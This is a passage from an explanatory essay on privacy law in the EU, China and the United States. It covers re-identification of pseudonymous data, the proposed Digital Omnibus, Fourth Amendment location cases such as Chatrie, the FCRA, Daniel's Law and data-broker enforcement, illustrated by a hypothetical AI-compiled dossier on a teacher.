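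*Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 54-page decision. Xandr argued that it had only followed Grindr's instructions, but the regulator found that Xandr made its own decisions about the data and profited from it. Xandr had also deleted documentation while it knew it was under investigation. The regulator set the fine according to Xandr's own turnover, which put the maximum at €20 million. For a company of Microsoft's size, 4% of turnover would be more than €9 billion.

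The complaint arrived in January 2020, and the decision covers data from July 2018 to April 2020. Xandr can still appeal. The case took almost seven years, and a fine can't retrieve copies of the data that other bidders may have kept. But the ruling matters for cases like that of the American priest, whom The Pillar traced through commercial records of Grindr use. Every company that handles such records in Europe now has reason to fear that a regulator will treat the records as data on sexual orientation, even if they contain no names.

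noyb's *Privacy win* (2026) welcomes the decision as a precedent, but warns that a planned reform could take online tracking identifiers out of the GDPR altogether.

### When coded data is personal

That warning concerns an old dispute about pseudonymous data, in which a code replaces each person's name and somebody usually has a key that connects the two. Lawyers disagreed about whether the data also counted as personal data for a company without the key.

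The Court of Justice ruled on 4 September 2025 in a case about the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks. After a Spanish bank collapsed, the SRB invited its former shareholders and creditors to comment. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each commenter's name, and only the SRB could match the codes to the names. The Court held that the comments were personal data for the SRB, but were personal data for Deloitte only if it had means "reasonably likely" to be used to identify the commenters. Either way, the SRB had to tell the commenters that Deloitte might receive their data, because that duty applied when the SRB collected the comments.

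The GDPR treats data as personal if someone could be identified from it by means reasonably likely to be used, taking into account factors such as cost, time and available technology. Cheaper re-identification can therefore turn more data into personal data without a change in the law. The agent that Thees and colleagues tested could often name a phone's owner from a simulated location history for about two dollars. A broker who holds such histories can no longer convincingly claim that identifying someone would take unreasonable effort.

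### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus. Part of it would write a version of the SRB ruling into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, so the company would have no GDPR duties for that information, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The Commission also wanted the power to specify when pseudonymised data stops being personal.

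Supporters want to let companies use data without duties that make little sense for them. Suppose a hospital gives a university coded records and keeps the key. If the university can't identify the patients, it can't write to them either, and holding it to the same duties as the hospital may discourage useful research. Michael McGrath, the responsible commissioner, insists that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*).

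The EU's data protection regulators objected to both changes. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they said that a definition should state what personal data is, not what it isn't, and that the Commission should not decide the law's scope by itself. Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that much advertising data would formally no longer count as personal, and that hostile states or criminals could exploit it further down the chain of brokers. He cites cases where such data helped track soldiers and political leaders. He adds that the Commission expects all its simplification packages together to save businesses less than €12 billion a year, about 0.07% of the EU's economic output.

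The critics have the better argument when data is sold. A broker could truthfully say that it had never identified anyone, and sell its files to a customer with an AI agent. Under a strict reading of "reasonable means", the files would still be personal data in the broker's hands, because the broker could run the same agent. But a regulator would have to prove this for each company, and by then the broker would have treated the files as unregulated for years. The supporters' hospital example is much stronger, because the hospital can check the data it releases and the university can promise not to identify patients.

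The member states' governments agreed on their own position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, it keeps the current definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation. But Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), an article on the German site netzpolitik.org, describes the definition as only ostensibly unchanged.

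Earlier drafts help explain this caution. According to *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026), a September compromise would have stated that pseudonymised data is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. This is close to what the Commission wanted, but in a different article of the law. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), had added a paragraph about passing such data to someone who can identify the person. That case matters most for data brokers, so much will depend on the final wording.

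The Council's position has also disappointed business groups. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argued in June that the emerging text gave more power to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal of the new definition from an early Council draft in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but still called for the whole package to be rejected.

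Another part of the Council's text may matter more for dossier agents. noyb says it would presume that a company has a legitimate interest whenever it uses personal data "in the context of AI", and calls this "digital expropriation". If that reading is right, the company that investigated Weller could claim the presumption because an AI agent did the searching. White and Rudl describe the provision mainly as a rule about training AI systems, and Rudl notes that people would keep their right to object. Profiling a named person is very different from training a model, and lawmakers could prevent confusion by saying so. The separate ban on using special category data would remain an obstacle to a dossier about Weller's health, though the Council also wants some exceptions to that ban, for AI training and biometric verification.

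None of this is law yet. The Council and the European Parliament must agree on a common text, and Parliament has not settled its own position. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, which scores them on privacy. Rudl reported in October that Parliament's position was due in February. Parliament's talks have since paused because of a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a notice dated 7 December 2026 from Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, which wants stronger simplification. For now, the existing definition and the SRB ruling still apply.

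### Disclosed information in China

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets companies use information that a person has made public, or that someone else has lawfully made public, within a "reasonable scope" and without asking her. She can refuse, and they need her consent if the use would have a major effect on her rights and interests, as a dossier that lost Weller a headship surely would. Medical facts and records of a person's movements count as sensitive and generally require separate consent. The law doesn't define a reasonable scope. Shortly before it took effect, courts in Suzhou and Beijing reached opposite conclusions about companies that republished official court judgments and kept them online after the people named in them objected. Like the GDPR, the law exempts what individuals do for personal or family purposes. State bodies don't need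 consent to carry out their legal duties, so the rule restrains a Chinese background-check company much more than it restrains the police.

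## Legal limits in the United States

Suppose Anna Weller lives in California and an American company sells a dossier based on her five traces. Unlike in Europe, the company doesn't need a legal basis for using her race result, because the United States has no general data protection law. Congress and the states have instead passed laws for particular uses, kinds of data and groups of people. Where none of those laws applies, people may usually collect and publish true facts from public sources.

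### Publishing private facts

Most states let people sue someone who publishes private facts about them, but the claim is narrow. Weller would have to prove that the company gave the facts publicity, that they were private, that a reasonable person would find their publication highly offensive, and that the public had no legitimate interest in them. Compiling a dossier isn't publicity, and in most states sending it to one school isn't either. Her house sale and race time were never private. She would have a better case against someone who posted the story of her treatment online under her real name, though that person could reply that she had already shared it on an open forum.

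A person can sue for defamation over a damaging false statement about them, even if it was made to only one other person. American law therefore protects people better against false inferences than against true ones, whereas the GDPR covers both.

States can't widen the claim over private facts much, because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech and the press. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), a Georgia television reporter had found the name of a murdered rape victim in public court records and broadcast it. The Supreme Court held that a state may not punish people for accurately publishing what such records contain.

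In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a newspaper had printed a rape victim's name from a report that a sheriff's office left in its press room. A jury awarded the woman $100,000, but the Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that if a newspaper lawfully obtains true information about a matter of public significance, a state can punish publication only to serve an interest "of the highest order".

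Publishing stolen information can be legal. In 2001 the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a public dispute, because he had taken no part in the recording. A newspaper that finds a senator's name in a leaked database could rely on that ruling. The ruling wouldn't protect someone who used the information for blackmail, which is a crime even when the secret is true.

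Facts don't become private again with age, either. In 2004 California's highest court rejected a claim by a man whose acquaintances had learned of his conviction from a television documentary years after he served his sentence. The European Court of Human Rights accepted an order to remove the Belgian driver's name in a rather similar case.

### The free-speech argument against privacy laws

A company that sells dossiers is less like a newspaper, but *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) gave data companies some of the same protection. Pharmacies were selling records of which drugs each doctor prescribed, and drug companies used them to plan sales visits. Vermont banned the sale and use of these records for marketing unless the doctor agreed, but let researchers and others use them. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3 because it singled out certain speakers and a certain message. The Court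 also said that creating and passing on information is speech.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argued more broadly in 2000 that a right to control information about yourself is a right to have the government stop other people from speaking about you. People can promise one another confidentiality, but a stranger who learns a fact has made no such promise. Volokh also feared that if courts made an exception for privacy, legislators would use it as a precedent for banning other speech that people find hurtful.

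In its 2025 court brief in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform LLC*, EPIC reads *Sorrell* more narrowly, as a ruling about laws that discriminate between viewpoints. It argues that laws on the commercial disclosure of personal information should face at most intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, requires a law to be the least restrictive way of serving a compelling interest.

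Older cases offer some support for the lighter test. In 1985 the Supreme Court gave less protection to a false credit report sent to five subscribers than to speech on public matters. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld a ban on selling marketing lists drawn from credit files.

Volokh's argument is strong against a law that forbids people from repeating something they know. It is much weaker against a rule on what a company may sell to one paying customer, because such a sale contributes nothing to public debate. But reporters buy the same reports, so a law that restricts every disclosure needs an exception for news.

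### Where obscurity counts

Three months before *Florida Star*, the Supreme Court had decided that compiling public facts did change their legal position. In *Reporters Committee* (1989), journalists asked the FBI for the criminal record of a businessman whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. Much of the record was already public in some courthouse or police station. The Court still let the FBI withhold its compiled version, because releasing it would destroy the "practical obscurity" of the scattered originals.

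The ruling interprets the Freedom of Information Act, under which people can request government documents. It lets a federal agency withhold a compilation, but it doesn't stop a private company from compiling its own from the same courthouse files.

A 1994 federal law allows state vehicle offices to release personal details only for purposes the law lists. Congress passed it a few years after a stalker killed an actress whose address a private investigator had gotten from California's vehicle records.

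The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government, also gives some protection against aggregation. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. A lower court reasoned that a month of trips reveals far more than any single trip, an argument known as the mosaic theory. The Supreme Court ruled against the police on the simpler ground that they had attached a device to his car, but five of the nine justices accepted that long-term tracking can itself invade privacy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority adopted much of this reasoning. Police had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used, and the Court held that they needed a warrant to obtain seven days or more of such records.

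The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) dealt with a much shorter period. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police got a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to search for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google handed over the data in three stages:

1. It gave police coded location records for all the phones inside the circle during one hour.
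2. The police shortened the list, and Google supplied two hours of movements for the remaining phones, including places outside the circle.
3. The police shortened the list again, and Google named three users, one of whom was the robber.

On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled by six votes to three that this was a search, because people reasonably expect their phone's location to be private. Google's Location History logged a phone about 720 times a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*, and was accurate to about 20 metres. The Court held that the amount of data taken doesn't matter, rejecting the government's argument that two hours reveal too little to count. It reasoned that a short record can still reveal a person's religion or love life, and that the police can choose their two hours from a complete record. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* concludes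 that the Fourth Amendment now covers phone tracking of any length.

This goes further than the mosaic theory, under which data deserved protection only in aggregate. The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, the rule that people give up Fourth Amendment protection for information they share with a business. Justice Elena Kagan answered that people don't share their location in that sense "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Court left it to the lower courts to decide whether the geofence warrant was valid (Paul Weiss, *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*).

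None of this stops police from reading Weller's five traces. The Supreme Court has never required a warrant to look at race results or an open forum, even though an AI agent can now read thousands of such pages about one person.

### When the government buys the data

Police would need a warrant to get a phone's location history from Google, but they can buy similar data from a broker. Rahbar (2022) explains in *Laundering Data* that the Fourth Amendment does not regulate open market transactions, so agencies argue that they may buy whatever any company could buy. A 1986 federal law stops phone and internet companies from simply giving customer records to the government, but it doesn't cover a broker that got its data from a weather app. The app can therefore sell location data to the broker, which can sell it to the police.

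The FBI told the Senate in March 2026 that it still buys location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). Engadget's *Don’t be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data* lists the Department of Homeland Security, the Secret Service and the IRS among the other buyers. The intelligence agencies published their first report on such purchases in September 2026. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, argues that Congress should require federal law enforcement to disclose its purchases too.

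Rahbar argues that *Carpenter* should already require a warrant for these purchases, since the records reveal the same things however the police get them. *Chatrie* strengthens that argument, because the Court denied that people truly share their location with the companies that collect it. The government can reply that a sale compels nobody to hand over data, and that it would be strange if advertisers could buy data that detectives couldn't. But advertisers don't have the power to arrest people, and the Fourth Amendment has always restrained the government more than private companies. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* notes that neither ruling settles whether purchases require a warrant, because in both cases the government had compelled a company to produce the records.

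Congress has considered closing the gap. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026, now before Congress, includes a new version that would ban the federal government from buying Americans' data from brokers, according to a summary from Rep. Lofgren's office. Another bill, the SAFE Act, would require a warrant for such purchases.

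Supporters hoped to pass these reforms together with the renewal of Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies. In April 2026 the House passed a three-year renewal that didn't require a warrant to look at Americans' data, but the Senate declined to take it up (The Washington Times, 2026). Section 702 lapsed on 12 June (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). Collection continues for now because in March a court approved it for a year (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

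In November some members of Congress wanted to renew Section 702 through the annual defence bill. Advocacy groups objected in a letter, reported in *Don’t put Section 702 spying law renewal in defense bill* (Starks, 2026), that also asked Congress to end federal purchases from data brokers. Reformers may do better by waiting, since a leading Democratic supporter of Section 702 quoted in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) expects "a very different 702" if the newly elected Congress writes it. Federal agencies can still buy this kind of data. In 2025 Montana became the first state to restrict its own police from doing so, by requiring a warrant.

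### Reports for jobs, credit and housing

A school that buys Weller's dossier to decide whether to hire her must follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a federal law from 1970. The FCRA covers reports on a person's finances, character, reputation or way of life that a company supplies for decisions about jobs, credit, insurance or housing. It applies even if every fact comes from a public source. For a job application, the process should work like this:

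1. The school tells Weller in a separate document that it wants a report, and she agrees in writing.
2. The company compiles the report, using reasonable procedures to make it as accurate as possible. It needs her specific consent to include medical information.
3. If the report might cost her the job, the school gives her a copy before it decides.
4. She can dispute mistakes, and the company usually has 30 days to investigate.
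5. If the school rejects her because of the report, it tells her so and names the company.

The company must also leave out most negative information after seven years and bankruptcies after ten. But these federal time limits don't apply to jobs paying $75,000 or more, which would probably include a headship.

People-search sites try to stay outside the FCRA by telling customers not to use their reports for hiring or renting. Such a notice doesn't protect a company that sells reports to employers anyway. In 2012 Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle charges that it had sold reports to employers without following the law. In 2023 TruthFinder and a sister site, Instant Checkmate, paid $5.8 million to settle similar charges, along with a claim that they had misled customers about people's criminal records.

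The FCRA regulates companies that regularly supply reports to others, so the school can generally avoid it more easily by having a member of staff run an AI agent and read the results. California fills a small part of this gap by requiring employers to give applicants copies of certain public records that the employers find themselves, such as records of arrests and lawsuits, but this doesn't cover race results.

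It is less clear whether the AI tool's provider counts as a reporting company. In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold AI, which makes hiring software, arguing that the scores it gives candidates fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in December 2024 to bring many more data brokers under the law but withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

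Victims of a mistake may also have no right to sue over it. One lawsuit covered 8,185 people whom the credit bureau TransUnion had labeled possible terrorists or drug traffickers because their names resembled names on a government list. TransUnion hadn't compared anything else, not even birth dates. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a business could claim damages, since the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm from the label. Someone falsely accused in a broker's database may therefore be unable to sue until a customer has seen the accusation.

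If Weller's report is correct, anti-discrimination law won't help her much. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects many people with mental illnesses, but it expressly excludes compulsive gambling.

### State privacy laws and inferences

About twenty states have general privacy laws, which typically let people see and delete data that larger companies hold about them, and opt out of its sale. But these laws exempt publicly available information. In California, the exemption covers government records and anything a company reasonably believes was lawfully made public by the person or by widely distributed media. It also covers information that someone else published after learning it from the person, unless the person had asked them to limit the audience. Weller's house sale is clearly exempt, and her race result, her biography and her sister's caption probably are too.

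In March 2022 California's attorney general gave the opinion that a company's inferences about a consumer are personal information if the company uses them to build a profile, even if it drew them entirely from public records. Weller could therefore ask the company whether it had concluded that she had a gambling problem. The company could leave the house sale out of its answer and would not have to reveal a method that is a trade secret. Courts don't have to follow the attorney general's opinions, but they usually give them weight.

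In February 2025, California's privacy regulator applied the same idea to Background Alert, a people-search company that had used public records to infer who might be connected with whom. The company told customers that it was "scary" how much they could find out. It hadn't registered as a data broker, and agreed to close until the end of 2028 or pay $50,000. A conclusion can be personal information even when the facts behind it are exempt, which is the closest an American consumer law comes to Solove's view of aggregation.

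### The Delete Act

Californians can also have their data deleted without knowing which brokers hold it. Under the Delete Act of 2023, the state opened a platform, DROP, in January 2026 that sends a single deletion request to every registered broker. Brokers had to start using it on 1 August. They must check it at least every 45 days and, within another 45 days, delete the data of everyone they can match. They must also keep deleting any data they later acquire about those people. This is a big improvement on the site-by-site opt-outs that Consumer Reports tested.

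A broker that fails to comply risks a fine of $200 per request per day. If it ignored 1,000 requests for 30 days, the fine could reach $6 million.

The platform's first results are the brokers' own status reports, which can show that a broker has processed a request but not that the data is gone. The brokers' first independent audits aren't due until 2028. DROP also excludes publicly available information and data covered by the FCRA, so a people-search site could delete a woman's phone number but keep her property records. She might need another way to get her address removed.

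Other states are following slowly. New Jersey's data broker law took effect in June 2026 and bans some sales of sensitive data, but the state has postponed broker registration until spring, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*.

### Daniel's Law

In some states, officials have stronger privacy rights than everyone else. New Jersey passed Daniel's Law after a lawyer found a federal judge's home address, killed her son and shot her husband. The law lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and their close families ask a company to remove their home addresses and unlisted phone numbers (EPIC, 2025; news coverage of the lawsuits). If the company refuses, they can claim at least $1,000 per violation. Atlas Data Privacy, which sends these requests for about 20,000 people, has sued many companies. A company that ignored one request from each of those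 people could owe about $20 million.

The brokers argue that the law restricts true speech because of its content and therefore must survive strict scrutiny. The New Jersey Attorney General's *Atlas Data Privacy v. We Inform* (2025) argues that laws protecting the home have long coexisted with the First Amendment and that most of the disclosures are commercial speech. Atlas Data Privacy (2025) wants the courts to apply the test from *Florida Star*, which it says governs all claims that protect privacy.

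The brokers defeated West Virginia's version of the law in court. In August 2025, a trial court held that disclosing personal data is speech and applied strict scrutiny, according to extracts from the ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). The law let officials claim damages without first asking for removal or proving that the company knew it was doing anything wrong, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *West Virginia's Daniel's Law Held Facially Unconstitutional* (2025). It also had no exemption for news reporting, according to *Jackson v. Thomson Reuters America Corporation* (2026) by RCFP, a group that defends press freedom. On 27 October 2026, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the law was unconstitutional, according to Smalley's *Court strikes down West Virginia law barring disclosure* (2026).

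New Jersey's law is easier to defend because officials must first send a request, and a company that has received one can hardly claim it didn't know. In April 2026 a federal judge upheld the law even against a firm that supplies data for political fundraising (Bloomberg Law, *New Jersey Daniel’s Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit*, 2026). But in August the state's highest court held that officials who claim actual damages need not prove anything about the company's state of mind (Clark Hill, *New Jersey Supreme Court Holds Daniel’s Law Contains No Mens Rea Requirement*, 2026).

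First Amendment experts interviewed for Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* think this has probably doomed the law. Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal* reports that the Third Circuit, which will decide the appeal, has let the lawsuits continue in the meantime. Whatever the court decides, Weller can't use the law. A teacher hiding from a violent husband may need her address removed as badly as any judge, but she has to rely on ordinary opt-outs or on the programmes in most states that give victims of abuse a substitute address for official records.

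### Faces, doxxing and stalking

Illinois has had the strictest American law on face recognition since 2008. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act, a private company needs a person's written consent before it measures their face to create a template for recognising them. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was careless and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. The law doesn't exempt faces in public photographs.

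In 2021 an Illinois judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Clearview AI, which had argued that the First Amendment protected its face database. Clearview settled the next year and agreed to stop selling the database to most private businesses nationwide. In a separate settlement, approved in March 2025, people whose faces it had copied received a claim to 23% of the company, worth about $52 million at the time, because Clearview couldn't afford to pay cash. Illinois residents achieved more against Clearview than European regulators did, since the company isn't known to have paid the regulators' fines. The Illinois law doesn't cover ordinary photographs, though, so an agent could still find Weller's pictures by searching for her name.

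Illinois has let victims of doxxing sue since 2024. The law covers anyone who publishes another person's personal information without consent, either to harm or harass that person or in reckless disregard of that risk, if the person then suffers serious consequences such as fear of injury. Several other states have similar laws, some of them criminal. The federal stalking law makes it a crime to use the internet repeatedly to harass or intimidate someone in ways that cause fear or serious distress.

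These laws depend on the person's intentions, so they do not punish a reporter who names a corrupt mayor. For the same reason, the police may have no grounds to act against a man who quietly builds a file on his former wife until he goes to her home.

### Action against location brokers

The FTC has no general privacy law to enforce against brokers, so it relies mainly on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2024 it brought cases against the location brokers X-Mode, InMarket, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, and the resulting orders limit how they use or sell data about people's movements. Gravy Analytics, for example, may no longer sell location data about sensitive places such as clinics and churches. But its order has exceptions for national security and law enforcement, which leave some room for government purchases.

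Each order binds only one company, and the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Phone companies face larger penalties because a separate law requires them to protect customers' information. The Federal Communications Commission fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million over selling access to customers' locations. Techdirt reports that the Supreme Court backed the commission 8–1 in June 2026. The law for phone companies doesn't apply to a weather app that sells the same person's location to a broker.

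### Scraping

Platforms can sue companies that collect their users' pages, but their best legal argument depends on whether the pages were behind a login. The company hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles and used them to tell employers which of their staff might soon leave. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that hiQ had probably not broken the main federal anti-hacking law, because anyone could read the profiles without a password. LinkedIn still won its claim under its user agreement, which banned scraping and fake accounts, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000.

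In 2024 a judge rejected Meta's contract claim against another scraper, Bright Data, because Meta hadn't shown that Bright Data collected anything while logged in. The forum where "tern44" wrote requires an email address, so it could probably enforce its terms against an investigator who joined. The race organisers would have a harder time because anyone can read their results. In either case, normally the website, not Weller, could sue over a broken user agreement.

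### One dossier, three users

Suppose the company offers Weller's dossier to her former husband, to the school considering her for a headship and to a local police force.

| | Buying the dossier | Making their own from public pages | Using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former husband | Usually legal | Usually legal | Illegal to stalk, threaten or blackmail her |
| School | Legal if she agrees in writing | Usually legal without her agreement | Must show her a bought report before rejecting her because of it |
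| Police force | Usually legal, but unsettled for phone locations | Legal without a warrant | Need enough evidence for an arrest or search |

The husband faces the fewest legal limits before he acts. The FCRA restricts what he can buy if the company treats the dossier as a report for employers, but a people-search site can sell him much the same facts for his own curiosity. The seller may be liable for the consequences, at least in New Hampshire. In 1999 a man there paid an online investigation company for a woman's workplace address, waited outside and killed her. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), the state's highest court held that an investigator must take reasonable care before selling someone's personal information, because stalking is a foreseeable result. An AI company might owe similar care when its agent finds an address, but courts outside New Hampshire don't have to follow this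 ruling.

The school has the most legal duties if it buys the dossier. Weller would then see the gambling claim before losing the job and could dispute it. If the school runs its own agent, she may never hear about the search, even though its results are more likely to contain unchecked mistakes. The law thus gives employers a reason to run these searches themselves, which AI is making cheap to do.

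The police can read all five traces without a warrant. Suppose the company adds seven weeks of phone locations, which show Weller at the clinic every night. After *Chatrie*, the police would need a warrant to make Google hand over such a record, but courts haven't decided whether the police need one to buy it. Weller may never get the chance to challenge the purchase, because the police can use the dossier to find a witness and then rely only on what the witness tells them.
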